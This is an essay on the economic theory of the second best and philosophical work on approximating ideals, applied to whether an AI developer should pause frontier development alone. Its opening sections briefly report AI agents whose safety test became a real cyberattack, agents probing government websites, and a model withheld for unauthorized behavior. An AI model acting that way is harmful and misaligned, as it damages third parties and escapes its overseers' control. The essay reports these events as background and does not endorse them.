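# The theory of the second best and unilateral restraint in AI development

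## The argument that pausing alone makes things worse

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics, the study of which economic arrangements leave people better off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved it in 1956. Roughly, if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. Philosophers later applied the idea to justice, and similar reasoning now appears in the debate over whether an AI company should hold back when its competitors will not.

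The companies in that debate are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. Many people who work for them think that the whole industry may have to slow down at some point. But there is a worry that a company that stopped by itself would lose its lead to less careful competitors, leaving the world in more danger than if it had carried on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a version of this worry. The second-best argument concludes from it that the company may continue.

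Here, the "careful developer" is a company willing to observe the limits that everyone ought to observe, and its "rivals" are the companies it expects to ignore them. Any company can consider itself the careful developer, and its rivals may see themselves the same way.

### What counts as a pause

A developer can hold back at any of several stages in building a frontier model. The first is pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The company then tests the model, releases it, and uses it internally, increasingly to help with research on the next model.

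Developers stopped or delayed training several times in 2026. In August OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background a July incident in which a safety test turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI stopped training again in September, after its agents had probed government websites; KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months. Anthropic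 then put off pretraining its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its makers intend.

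A company can also finish a model and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did in late September with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that gain against unauthorized behavior. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of the product, but by itself it does little to slow research, since the developer still has the model.

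Holding back research is the least visible kind of pause and possibly the most effective. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares this wait with the six-week pretraining delay. It estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Eli Lifland, of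 the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the first is a little low. Still, on these figures the effect of a pause depends on what is paused, so we could infer very little about a two-year halt to research from evidence that six weeks without pretraining did no harm.

Each of these is a lone pause if one developer stops or slows frontier development while its rivals continue. Outsiders cannot always tell when that has happened. Commenters on both the OpenAI and Anthropic announcements asked whether the company had given anything up, or had relabeled a training setback or a natural gap between runs as a pause.

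### Why developers might owe each other a pause

The case for slowing down together starts from AI's growing role in its own development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they wanted industry and governments to be able to gain time. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

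Buying time is useful only if there is something to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that calls for a pause in 2023 failed on this point because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei explicitly wants a slower pace, not a halt. Lifland wants to halt AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

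These disagreements are about ideal restraint, meaning the limits on developing and releasing dangerous AI that every developer ought to observe if all the others did too. Some objections to pausing are objections to including a pause in that ideal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. The first is a second-best reason, since it depends on what others will do. The other two would apply even if every developer were ready to stop. Anyone persuaded by those two doesn't need the second-best argument, which matters only to people who think a general pause would be right.

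### Full and partial compliance

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard vocabulary for this kind of problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called ideal theory, Rawls asked what a perfectly just society would be like if everyone in it acted justly and did their share. He called this assumption strict compliance, though many later writers call it full compliance. Nonideal theory deals with partial compliance, where some people fail to do what justice requires. *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of his work, notes that the theory of punishment is one of his examples. Rawls accepted that the nonideal problems are the urgent ones in everyday life, but he thought people would understand them better if they worked out the ideal first.

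Full compliance in AI would mean that every developer observed ideal restraint, but we have partial compliance at best. Rawls's ideal theory assumes favorable circumstances as well as full compliance, as May (2021) points out in *Why Strict Compliance?*. *Pacing the Frontier* describes unfavorable circumstances, in which nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. A rival that could safely stop but refuses to is failing to comply, whereas one that would stop if it could check that the others had stopped might need only better verification tools.

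Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, distinguishes an agent's own expected failures from those of other agents, a distinction the AI debate often blurs. His example is Professor Procrastinate, a character he takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A journal asks the professor to review a paper. He ought to accept and do it on time, but if he accepts, he will put it off, which would be worse for the author and the journal than a refusal. Enoch thinks this prediction doesn't cancel the professor's duty to accept and deliver, because "I'm not going to" is no answer to "you ought to". Given that he will delay, he should at least decline, but that is a fallback for someone already failing to do what he should. If the professor has an assistant who decides which requests to accept, however, the professor's habits are part of the assistant's situation, and the assistant simply ought to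 decline.

A developer is in the assistant's position with respect to its rivals and in the professor's position with respect to itself. It can cite what its competitors will do as a reason, but it can't cite what its own board and management will insist on in the same way. A remark such as "no company could hold back in this market" tends to treat the two as the same.

In a footnote, Enoch allows for an odd exception that may apply to AI development. Some duties bind each party only as long as the others do their part. One party's refusal may then cause the others to refuse, and their refusal may dissolve the first party's duty. If the duty to pause has this form, a developer could escape it by announcing that it will not pause.

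### Five premises

Written out in full, the second-best argument needs five premises:

1. When others do not comply, the best act need not be the one that the ideal requires.
2. The careful developer may take its rivals' noncompliance as given.
3. A lone pause would in fact make the outcome worse.
4. A developer may do what makes the outcome best, even if the ideal forbids it.
5. The evidence is good enough to act on.

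These premises are supposed to imply that the careful developer may continue. They are different kinds of claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

Premise 1 draws on the economists' theorem. The words "need not be" leave open that a pause is still the best act when rivals carry on, so the premise removes one reason for pausing (that the ideal includes it) without giving any reason to continue.

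The events of 2026 make premise 2 harder to defend. In February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace on September 12. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each independently decided to delay training. A lab can easily endorse a slower pace without slowing down, and we can't infer from either company's delay what the others did in those weeks. Still, these events show that rivals' behavior can change. Lifland would test whether rivals will slow down by pausing first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would conclude that China will race regardless only if negotiations fail.

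Premise 3 is a forecast about the world's loss, not the company's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. That may explain why companies rarely slow down, but losing customers makes the world less safe only if those customers' money ends up funding something more dangerous.

A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post puts rough numbers on the forecast: an 80% chance that things go well if the careful developer builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone is a bad bet. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that the careful developer is certain to get there first if it continues and certain not to if it stops. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that it has a 50% chance of being first if it continues and a 40% chance if it takes a limited pause. Continuing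 then gives a good outcome 70% of the time. The pause does equally well if the extra time raises the developer's own odds of success from 80% to 85%, and better if the gain is larger. So a person can think the rivals much more dangerous and still favor a lone pause. The choice depends largely on how much of its lead the developer would lose and how much safer the pause would make its AI.

Premise 4 is an ethical claim, so no forecast can establish it. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose billions of people to a serious risk without their consent may refuse to take part even while granting that a rival would impose a larger risk. Amodei may accept the premise only within limits. He writes in *Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible, and he does not make this conditional on others stopping too.

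Premise 5 can be false even if the first four are true. The numbers above are guesses, usually made by the careful developer, which has a lot of money at stake in the answer.

### Three conclusions

People also draw different conclusions from the argument, often without noticing that they have moved from one to another. The mildest is that a company is not required to pause alone. The five premises as they stand support only this conclusion, which leaves a company free to pause anyway, for instance because its staff will not work on something they believe could kill people.

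To reach the stronger conclusion that a lone pause is wrong, premise 4 has to change from "may" to "must", so that a developer must do whatever makes the outcome best. That premise is far more demanding, because it would oblige careful people to build dangerous systems whenever they would do it slightly better than the next company, even if they wanted no part in it.

The argument does not support the strongest conclusion, that any departure from ideal restraint is allowed once rivals have broken the rules. Premise 3 compares pausing with continuing but does not address how to continue. Testing a model before release, guarding its weights against theft, reporting incidents honestly and supporting regulation are separate acts with separate effects, and a developer that wants to drop one of them has to show that dropping it would improve the outcome. Most of them would reduce a developer's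 lead far less than a long pause would.

Developers already sort their restraints in roughly this way. In the plan Amodei set out in September, Anthropic commits unilaterally to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. It leaves limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the hardest step to talks with authoritarian governments. Lifland is stricter, and would have the US resume development only as slowly as it can without losing, even if negotiations fail and China is determined to race.

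## What Lipsey and Lancaster proved

The first premise of the second-best argument goes back to "The General Theory of Second Best", an article that Lipsey and Lancaster wrote at the London School of Economics. Economists already knew that under strict conditions a perfectly competitive market is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. No real economy meets all of those conditions. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) presents the article as a refutation of the strategy of coming as close to perfect competition as possible when some of the conditions aren't met.

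In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls reading about customs unions and realizing that many economists, himself included, had found the same result in different settings without noticing how general it was. Lancaster worked out a proof the same afternoon. They seem to have hurried. Gradoz (2025) reports in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that the printed version contained mathematical errors and that both men later reprinted a corrected version from 1973, in which the main result still holds.

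### A polluting monopoly

A small invented market illustrates the idea. Buyers will take Q units of a good at a price of P = 100 − Q, so the price has to fall for sales to rise. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 30 worth of pollution damage to people who neither make nor buy it, so its full cost to society is 50.

Welfare here means what the goods are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage they do. If Q units are made, the first is worth about 100 to its buyer and the last is worth 100 − Q, so together they are worth 100Q − Q²/2. Subtracting the 50 that each unit costs society leaves welfare of 50Q − Q²/2. This is highest at 50 units, where the last unit is worth exactly 50 to its buyer.

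This market has two problems, a monopoly and pollution that nobody pays for. A monopolist has to cut its price on all units to sell one more, so the extra unit brings in only 100 − 2Q. The monopolist stops expanding output when that revenue falls to its own cost of making the unit. Competing firms would keep producing until the price fell to that cost. A pollution tax of 30 raises the seller's cost from 20 to 50. Tax payments don't affect total welfare, since the government gains what the firms and their customers lose.

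| Arrangement | Units made | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Monopoly, tax of 30 | 25 | 75 | 937.5 |
| Competition, tax of 30 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

Breaking up the untaxed monopoly and taxing the pollution together raise welfare by 50, but either reform alone lowers it. The monopolist's high price already discourages consumption, much as a tax would, and holds output at 40 units, slightly below the best level of 50. Breaking up the monopoly without a tax removes the only check on pollution and lowers welfare by 400. Taxing the pollution without breaking up the monopoly cuts output that is already too low and lowers welfare by 262.5.

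Suppose now that the government can't break up the monopoly. What tax should it set? It wants 50 units, and the monopolist will make 50 only if its cost per unit is zero, because 100 − 2 × 50 = 0. So the best policy is to pay this polluter a subsidy of 20 a unit. The ideal includes a tax of 30, and once the monopoly is fixed, even the sign of the right tax changes. (In a market this simple the subsidy recovers all of the ideal welfare, if the government can raise the money at no cost. With more goods, something is normally lost.)

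### The general proof

Lipsey and Lancaster proved their result for any problem of maximizing one quantity within a limit. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the amounts of n goods, and let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the welfare they produce. The limit is an equation, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, which describes the combinations of goods the economy can make at full capacity.

Write Fᵢ for the welfare added by a small increase in good i, per unit of the increase, with the other amounts held fixed. Gᵢ is the capacity that the same increase uses up. At the best point, every good must yield the same welfare per unit of capacity, since otherwise the economy could gain by moving capacity from one good to another. Call this common yield λ. Then for every good

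Fᵢ = λGᵢ.

Choose one good, n, as a standard of comparison, and divide the equation for each of the others by the equation for n. The λ cancels, leaving

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the amount of good n that would make up for losing one unit of good i. The right side is the amount of good n that the economy must give up to make one more unit of good i. Economists call these the marginal rate of substitution and the marginal rate of transformation, and in the ideal case they are equal for every good.

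Now suppose that something prevents the first of these equations from holding:

F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

If k is 1.5, for example, a monopolist might sell good 1 at one and a half times its cost while good n sells at cost. A critic objected that real monopolists don't keep a fixed markup. Lipsey agrees, and explains that k was only an illustration of the many obstacles that nobody can remove.

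The task is to maximize F again, this time respecting both the limit on production and the broken condition. Let Hᵢ be the amount by which a small increase in good i would change F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ, the expression that now has to stay at zero. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, β for production (it plays the part that λ played before) and μ for the broken condition. The requirement for each good becomes

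Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ.

Dividing by the equation for good n as before gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βGᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βGₙ)].

This is the old condition multiplied by a correction factor, so the old condition holds only if the factor equals 1. The factor would equal 1 if μ were zero, but then all the original conditions would hold, including the one that k rules out. Otherwise, Hᵢ/Gᵢ must equal Hₙ/Gₙ, which means that goods i and n disturb the broken condition equally for each unit of capacity they use. This is not true in general.

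The H terms capture the interaction between goods. When the optimum condition for good 1 isn't met, a change in good 2 matters both directly and because it may change how much of good 1 people buy. Gradoz quotes Lancaster's illustration of an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a second monopoly that the government regulates. Under the ideal rule, the regulated firm would charge what its last unit costs to make, but Lancaster showed that it should generally charge more. If the two monopolies sell substitutes, a low regulated price would draw customers away from the other monopoly, whose sales are already too small.

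Lipsey contributed an example from trade in which the correction can go in any direction. A small country makes good X and imports goods Y and Z. It charges a fixed duty on Z, so people buy too little Z and too much X. Ideally there would be no duties, but the duty on Z is staying, so the question is what the duty on Y should be.

- If people use Y together with X, it should be higher than the duty on Z, since dearer Y also discourages purchases of X.
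- If Y is a substitute for both of the others, it should be above zero but below the duty on Z.
- If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidize Y, because cheaper Y leads them to buy more Z.

Knowing that Z carries a duty therefore doesn't help set the duty on Y unless we also know how people use the three goods.

### What does not follow

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote, as Wiens quotes them, that once one condition fails, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The Paretian conditions are the equations for the ideal. "In general" means that the old conditions describe the new optimum only in special cases, not that a policy that moves toward one of them will usually do harm.

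A step can fall short of the best available policy and still be an improvement. In the case of the polluting monopoly, this depends on the damage per unit and the size of the step. Each half of the reform reduces welfare when the damage is 30 a unit. If the damage were below 20, however, competition alone would be better than the untaxed monopoly, and if it were above about 53, a tax equal to the damage would be an improvement even with the monopoly still in place. Now suppose the damage is 30 and the government lets in just one competitor. On the standard model, in which each firm chooses its output in light of the other's, the two would make about 53 units between them and welfare would rise from 1,200 to about 1,244, even though full competition would sharply reduce welfare.

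Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, describes the theorem as purely negative. It gives economists a reason not to apply the rules for an ideal economy to one market at a time, because doing so may raise or lower welfare. Some critics took it to mean that governments should do nothing until they had calculated the second-best optimum for the whole economy. Lipsey replies that if he had believed this, he would never have given policy advice.

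Some of the original conditions may still apply in the second best, because the goods they involve don't affect the broken one. Some obstacles don't break any of the conditions. If the economy has less capacity, G changes, but maximizing F again yields equations of the same form, and society should go on meeting all of them. Wiens stresses that the theorem applies only to particular kinds of constraint and that others call for exactly the adjustments one would expect. A careful developer that is short of money or computing power has a smaller budget, which gives it no second-best reason to change its rules, but a rival that refuses to pause is more like the broken condition.

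### When the parts do not interact

Suppose that the monopoly and the pollution are in two unrelated industries, each with the same demand and production cost as before. In one, a monopolist makes a clean product. Breaking up that firm raises its output from 40 units to 80 and welfare from 2,400 to 3,200. In the other, competing firms pollute, and a tax of 30 cuts their output from 80 units to 50 and raises welfare from 800 to 1,250. The first reform raises welfare by 800 and the second by 450, whether or not the government carries out the other, so it can safely do either one alone.

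This property is called separability, which means that how much one variable adds to value does not depend on the level of the others. In the proof, if the welfare from each good and the capacity it uses depend only on the amount of that good, then Hᵢ is zero for every good except good 1 and the reference good n. For any two of the remaining goods, i and j, the original condition Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ still holds. The rule for choosing between them therefore stays the same, though their amounts may change because the distortion has moved resources around.

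Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston raised this exception in 1965, and later economists worked out the exact conditions for it. Lipsey accepts the point and says that he and Lancaster meant to exclude such cases by assuming a "general equilibrium", in which everything depends on everything else. But he doesn't think the exception matters much in practice, since he knows of few cases, if any, in which anyone has demonstrated separability in a real economy.

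Separability is a strict requirement. Goods must have no side effects on one another. Lipsey adds that demand for the good whose price changes must have an elasticity of one, so that a price rise reduces sales in proportion and total spending on the good stays the same. Otherwise a higher price for bread leaves people with more or less money for everything else, which affects their other purchases. Wiens cites Yew-Kwang Ng's judgment that separability would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products and inputs.

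That argument concerns whole economies, where prices and household budgets connect almost everything. It is much weaker for a short list of safety measures at one company. An honest accident report may be about as valuable whatever the company's rivals do, but the value of a six-month delay could depend heavily on whether a rival overtakes the company during that time.

Separability doesn't guarantee that getting closer to the ideal is better, either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a variable that we can't raise as high as 6. The best level we can reach may be 2, even if the ideal level is above 6 and 5.9 is closer to it. To rule this out, we also have to assume that more of the variable is always better.

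### Is the theorem any use?

Some economists think the theory is empty. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, Richard Wagner says it fills "imaginary economic boxes", adapting a criticism that J. H. Clapham made in 1922 of other abstract categories in economics. Wagner thinks the model may be good for blackboard demonstrations, but that public issues call for plausible reasoning and cannot be settled by proof.

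Lipsey lists nine classes of ordinary market conditions that keep an economy from reaching the ideal, among them firms that set their own prices, missing information, pollution and government regulation. No economist has a model that includes all of them, so nobody can calculate the second-best policy for a whole economy. He also thinks economists can't even define the best allocation of resources in advance once firms are inventing new technology under real uncertainty. In his view, good advice needs theory, evidence and a lot of judgment about the particular case.

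Others have looked for general rules that would make the problem manageable. One is that a small dose of a corrective policy should help, because the first bit of correction in a badly distorted market brings a real gain while the first bit of distortion elsewhere costs almost nothing. Lipsey objects that this works only if the other market was undistorted to start with, and such markets are hard to find. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that analysts need only study activities that are already distorted and that the new policy would also affect, and he expected the overlap to be small. Lipsey would put the distorted share of the economy close to 100%, and he thinks analysts have to establish how far a policy's effects spread case by case. (Ng's theory of the third best is an attempt to say what to do when they can't.)

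Still, even if nobody can solve the whole problem, an analyst can use the theorem to decide which interactions to measure. Economists argued for decades, for example, about how to tax a polluting monopoly. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a tax equal to the full damage from pollution could do more harm than good in an industry with little competition. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from the tax would probably be much larger than any such harm. Both positions are consistent with the theorem, and only evidence about actual industries could decide between them.

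Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied the American cement industry, which a few large producers dominate and which emits a lot of carbon dioxide. They modeled how firms in each regional market choose their output, invest, enter and leave, and then simulated several ways of pricing carbon. Their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, reports that when each ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage, the best tax in inland markets is only $15. Foreign cement barely reaches those markets, so the gap is largely due to market power. Near the coast the best tax is $5, because imports that pollute just as much replace some of the lost domestic output. If the damage were $30 a ton, making firms buy permits at that price would reduce welfare by $18 billion. So Buchanan was right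 about this industry, at least at moderate estimates of the damage from carbon. But the best tax was still above zero, whereas in the invented market the best policy was a subsidy.

The oil market is a larger example. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares actual oil production from 1970 to 2021 with what a perfectly competitive market would have produced. Market power, mostly OPEC's, raised prices, so the world burned less oil. But OPEC's oil is on average cheaper and cleaner to extract than other oil, and when the cartel held some back, dirtier fields elsewhere made up part of the difference. The drop in consumption had a much larger effect on emissions, because more than 80% of oil's emissions come from burning it. On balance, market power prevented about 68 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions over the period, roughly three years'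 worth at the current rate of oil use.

Asker and colleagues estimate the climate benefit at about $4.1 trillion and find that it exceeds the cartel's cost in lost and misallocated production. That comparison assumes damage of $250 a ton, far above the figures in the cement study. It also depends on timing, because oil that the cartel leaves in the ground may be extracted later, and in their model delay is the main effect. They do not recommend OPEC as a climate policy, and they do not count what it cost consumers or how much wealth it moved from oil-buying to oil-selling countries.

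Measurement of this kind is now an established part of government. *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), a survey of the field's first sixty years, traces how second-best reasoning entered cost-benefit analysis, partly through Harberger's work. When a tax or a monopoly has distorted a market price, analysts replace that price with a "shadow price", an estimate of what the good is worth to society. Lipsey regards this as a successful use of the theory, though he warns that the estimates always leave out some distortions.

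He also answers the charge that second-best theory can justify almost any intervention. He argues that competitive markets are the best known method for allocating resources, so governments or private firms that want to depart from them need a well-reasoned and persuasive argument. A carefully designed temporary tariff to protect a new industry might pass that test, but the massive tariffs that many developing countries once had would not.

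## When coming closer to an ideal is not an improvement

Many political philosophers try to describe a perfectly just society. Goodin (1995), in *Political Ideals and Political Practice*, took the economists' theorem as a reason to doubt that we should get as close as we can to such a society when we can't fully achieve it. His example, as Wiens quotes it, is a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the buyer may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which has none of the three ideal features, to a new silver Ford, which has two.

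Goodin criticizes approximation reasoning, the inference that an option is better because it is closer to the ideal. In a simpler example from Amartya Sen, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either one to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. Someone who thinks a developer should pause alone, simply because every developer ought to pause, is making the same kind of inference.

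### The two pills

Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, credit David Estlund's book *Utopophobia* (2019) with the first systematic account of the mistake. Estlund calls the principle behind it Superset. According to Superset, if a set of conditions is valuable when all of them hold, then any situation in which only some of them hold would be better if more of them held, as long as none of the original ones was lost.

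Hammerton and Patra adapt an example of Estlund's to show how coming closer to an ideal can fail to be an improvement. One patient has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and uses a rub for the ankle and drops for the eyes. If the pharmacy runs out of drops, the patient should still use the rub. Another patient takes Pill A to suppress a critical heart condition and Pill B to relieve Pill A's debilitating side effects. If the pharmacy runs out of Pill B, taking Pill A alone may be a bad idea. If it runs out of Pill A, there are no side effects for Pill B to relieve.

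If the heart condition would otherwise be fatal, the side effects could be worth putting up with. To decide whether to take half of the prescription, the patient has to know which pill is missing and how bad each problem is. Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that meeting more of the conditions is better from the fact that meeting all of them would be good, though he doesn't deny that it often is better.

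Coming closer to an ideal can fail to be an improvement even when the parts of the ideal don't physically affect one another, as with a car's color and make. In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Goodin (2012) distinguishes two reasons this happens. One is interaction, as when better education helps people stay healthy and better health helps them keep a job. The other is attending to only some of the things that matter. A healthy life might include no tobacco, little alcohol and regular exercise, but nobody thinks the next best thing is to be perfect about smoking and drinking and never exercise at all. Goodin calls the lesson "cautionary rather than condemnatory", because whether the second best resembles the ideal depends on the facts of each case.

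### What the theorem covers

Hammerton and Patra deny that Lipsey and Lancaster proved all of this, though philosophers often write as if they had. The proof requires value to be a differentiable function of the things that produce it, which means roughly that its graph has no breaks or sharp corners. A car's color can't enter a function of that kind, so the proof doesn't apply to Goodin's buyer. The theorem also doesn't apply where the variables are separable, and many everyday examples include too little detail to tell whether their variables are.

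The examples do not depend on the theorem, however. Superset is a claim about every valuable set of conditions, so one counterexample, such as the pair of pills, is enough to refute it. The examples cannot show how often approximation fails.

Some philosophers also overstate the result. Goodin attributes to Lipsey and Lancaster the claim that the second best necessarily differs from the ideal in every respect, which Hammerton and Patra call a misreading. In fairness to Goodin, Lipsey and Lancaster themselves write in their summary that a second-best optimum is achieved "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". Wiens (2015) notes in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that economists know this wording is stronger than the proof supports.

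Wiens is more concerned about another misreading. Rawls derived his principles for a society whose members have a sense of justice and whose resources are adequate. Critics often argue that the real world lacks these conditions, so by the theorem we shouldn't necessarily follow the principles. But the optimum conditions in the proof correspond to Rawls's principles, not to the assumptions behind them. The theorem becomes relevant when one of the principles is unsatisfied, whatever the cause. If a society fails to secure equal basic liberties, for example, it should not necessarily still apply Rawls's principle for distributing wealth. If people lack a sense of justice but institutions get them to satisfy every principle anyway, the theorem gives no reason to depart from any of them.

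### When resemblance is good evidence

People usually reason by approximation because they can't work out the value of each option directly. According to Hammerton and Patra, the reasoner picks out the features that seem to matter, compares the options on those features, and treats the resulting order as evidence of which is better. The strength of that evidence depends on what is being compared. Weight alone perfectly ranks plain pieces of gold from the same foundry by market value. It ranks gold jewelry fairly well, though fine craftsmanship can make up for lower weight. It would be nearly useless for comparing a newly minted coin, an 1837 sovereign, and a bangle that Princess Diana wore.

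So approximation can be a sound rule of thumb for someone with good background beliefs. Suppose a doctor diagnoses two minor, unrelated conditions and sends the patient two bottles of pills, but the patient loses the instructions. Because unrelated conditions usually need separate treatments, the patient can reasonably guess that taking both is best and that taking one is better than taking neither. This conclusion has the same form as the one that failed for the heart patient, and the cases differ only in what each patient has reason to believe about the pills.

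Hammerton and Patra count one option as closer to the ideal than another only if it does at least as well on every relevant feature and better on at least one. On this account, the first mistake Goodin's car buyer would make is to think the Ford is closer to the Rolls-Royce than the Mercedes is. The Ford is newer than the Mercedes and the right color, but it is less luxurious. A one-year-old silver Jaguar, which they take to be more luxurious than the Mercedes, would be closer, and the buyer would have good reason to choose it. This strict test prevents many bad inferences, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

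Thresholds cause a different problem. In another of their examples, a saver plans to put an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund but turns out to have only $900. The saver has been advised that an extra contribution is worth making only if the government matches it. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, the saver's best option is to contribute the $900, which brings in another $900. But if the government pays a single bonus of $1,000 to people who contribute at least $1,000, contributing $900 brings in nothing, so the saver should keep the money.

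Someone who has the full $1,000 should contribute it under either policy, so the ideal is the same in both cases. A saver who has only $900 can't work out what to do from that ideal alone and has to find out how the government calculates the match.

### A just society in numbers

Wiens built a small model to show that the theorem can apply to basic principles as well as to policies and institutions. Some philosophers accept that it matters for policies and institutions but think it doesn't affect more basic principles. In the model, a society has a score from 0 to 1 for each of equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s). Its overall value is e × f × s, so a society that entirely lacks any one of them has no value. The scores must satisfy f + e²s² = 1, so a society can't have all three in full, and more equality or security means less freedom.

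The ideal society in this model has freedom of about 0.67, and equality and security of about 0.76 each. Wiens also describes it by the balance between its goods, using the method from the economists' proof:

f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es².

He then changes the problem in three ways. The table gives his results, along with the value that each implies.

| Situation | Equality | Freedom | Security | Value |
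|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.385 |
| f/s must be twice what the ideal rule prescribes | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.358 |
| Equality and security cost more freedom (f + 2e²s² = 1) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.272 |
| Equality cannot exceed 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.385 |

The first change breaks one of the rules of balance, and Wiens thinks the theorem's warning applies only to constraints of this kind. Freedom rises to 0.8, above its ideal level. (The society in the table is one of many equally good ones, because equality and security only need to multiply to about 0.45.) The balance between freedom and equality also departs from the ideal rule. Wiens concludes that when we can't have the right balance between freedom and security, we shouldn't aim for the right balance between freedom and equality either, even if we could achieve it.

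In this model, though, a society that breaks one rule can't still follow the other, because they are the same rule. Multiplying the first by s and the second by e turns both into f = 2e²s². This makes the model a weaker illustration than it looks, since the society has no choice left to make. The general proof doesn't depend on this coincidence, and Lipsey's example of the three traded goods involves a real choice.

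When equality and security become harder to achieve, society has less of both. When equality can't exceed 0.6, security rises to compensate, and the rule for balancing freedom against security still holds. In this example, the limit happens to leave society about as well off, because only the product of equality and security matters and 0.6 × 0.96 is about the same as 0.76 × 0.76. But Wiens's point about such limits holds more generally. Fixing the amount of good 1 adds a correction only to the equation for good 1. The other equations keep the form Fᵢ = βGᵢ, so the ideal rules for balancing the other goods against one another still apply.

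Wiens has shown which constraints disturb the equations in the proof, but approximating the ideal can fail under other constraints too. The rules that survive those constraints are about the balance between goods, and the right amount of each good can still change a great deal. When the pharmacy runs out of Pill B, for example, the shortage limits the amount of one good without breaking any rule of balance, yet the right dose of Pill A may drop from the full dose to nothing.

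### Getting closer over the long run

Wiens's *Assessing Ideal Theories* considers two ways to justify continuing to use an ideal as a target. The ideal's defenders could show that we are likely enough to reach it, which requires evidence about what causes the present situation and what could change it. Otherwise, they have to estimate what trying to approximate the ideal would actually lead to and compare that with the other feasible outcomes. But someone who has made that comparison already knows what to aim for and hardly needs the ideal.

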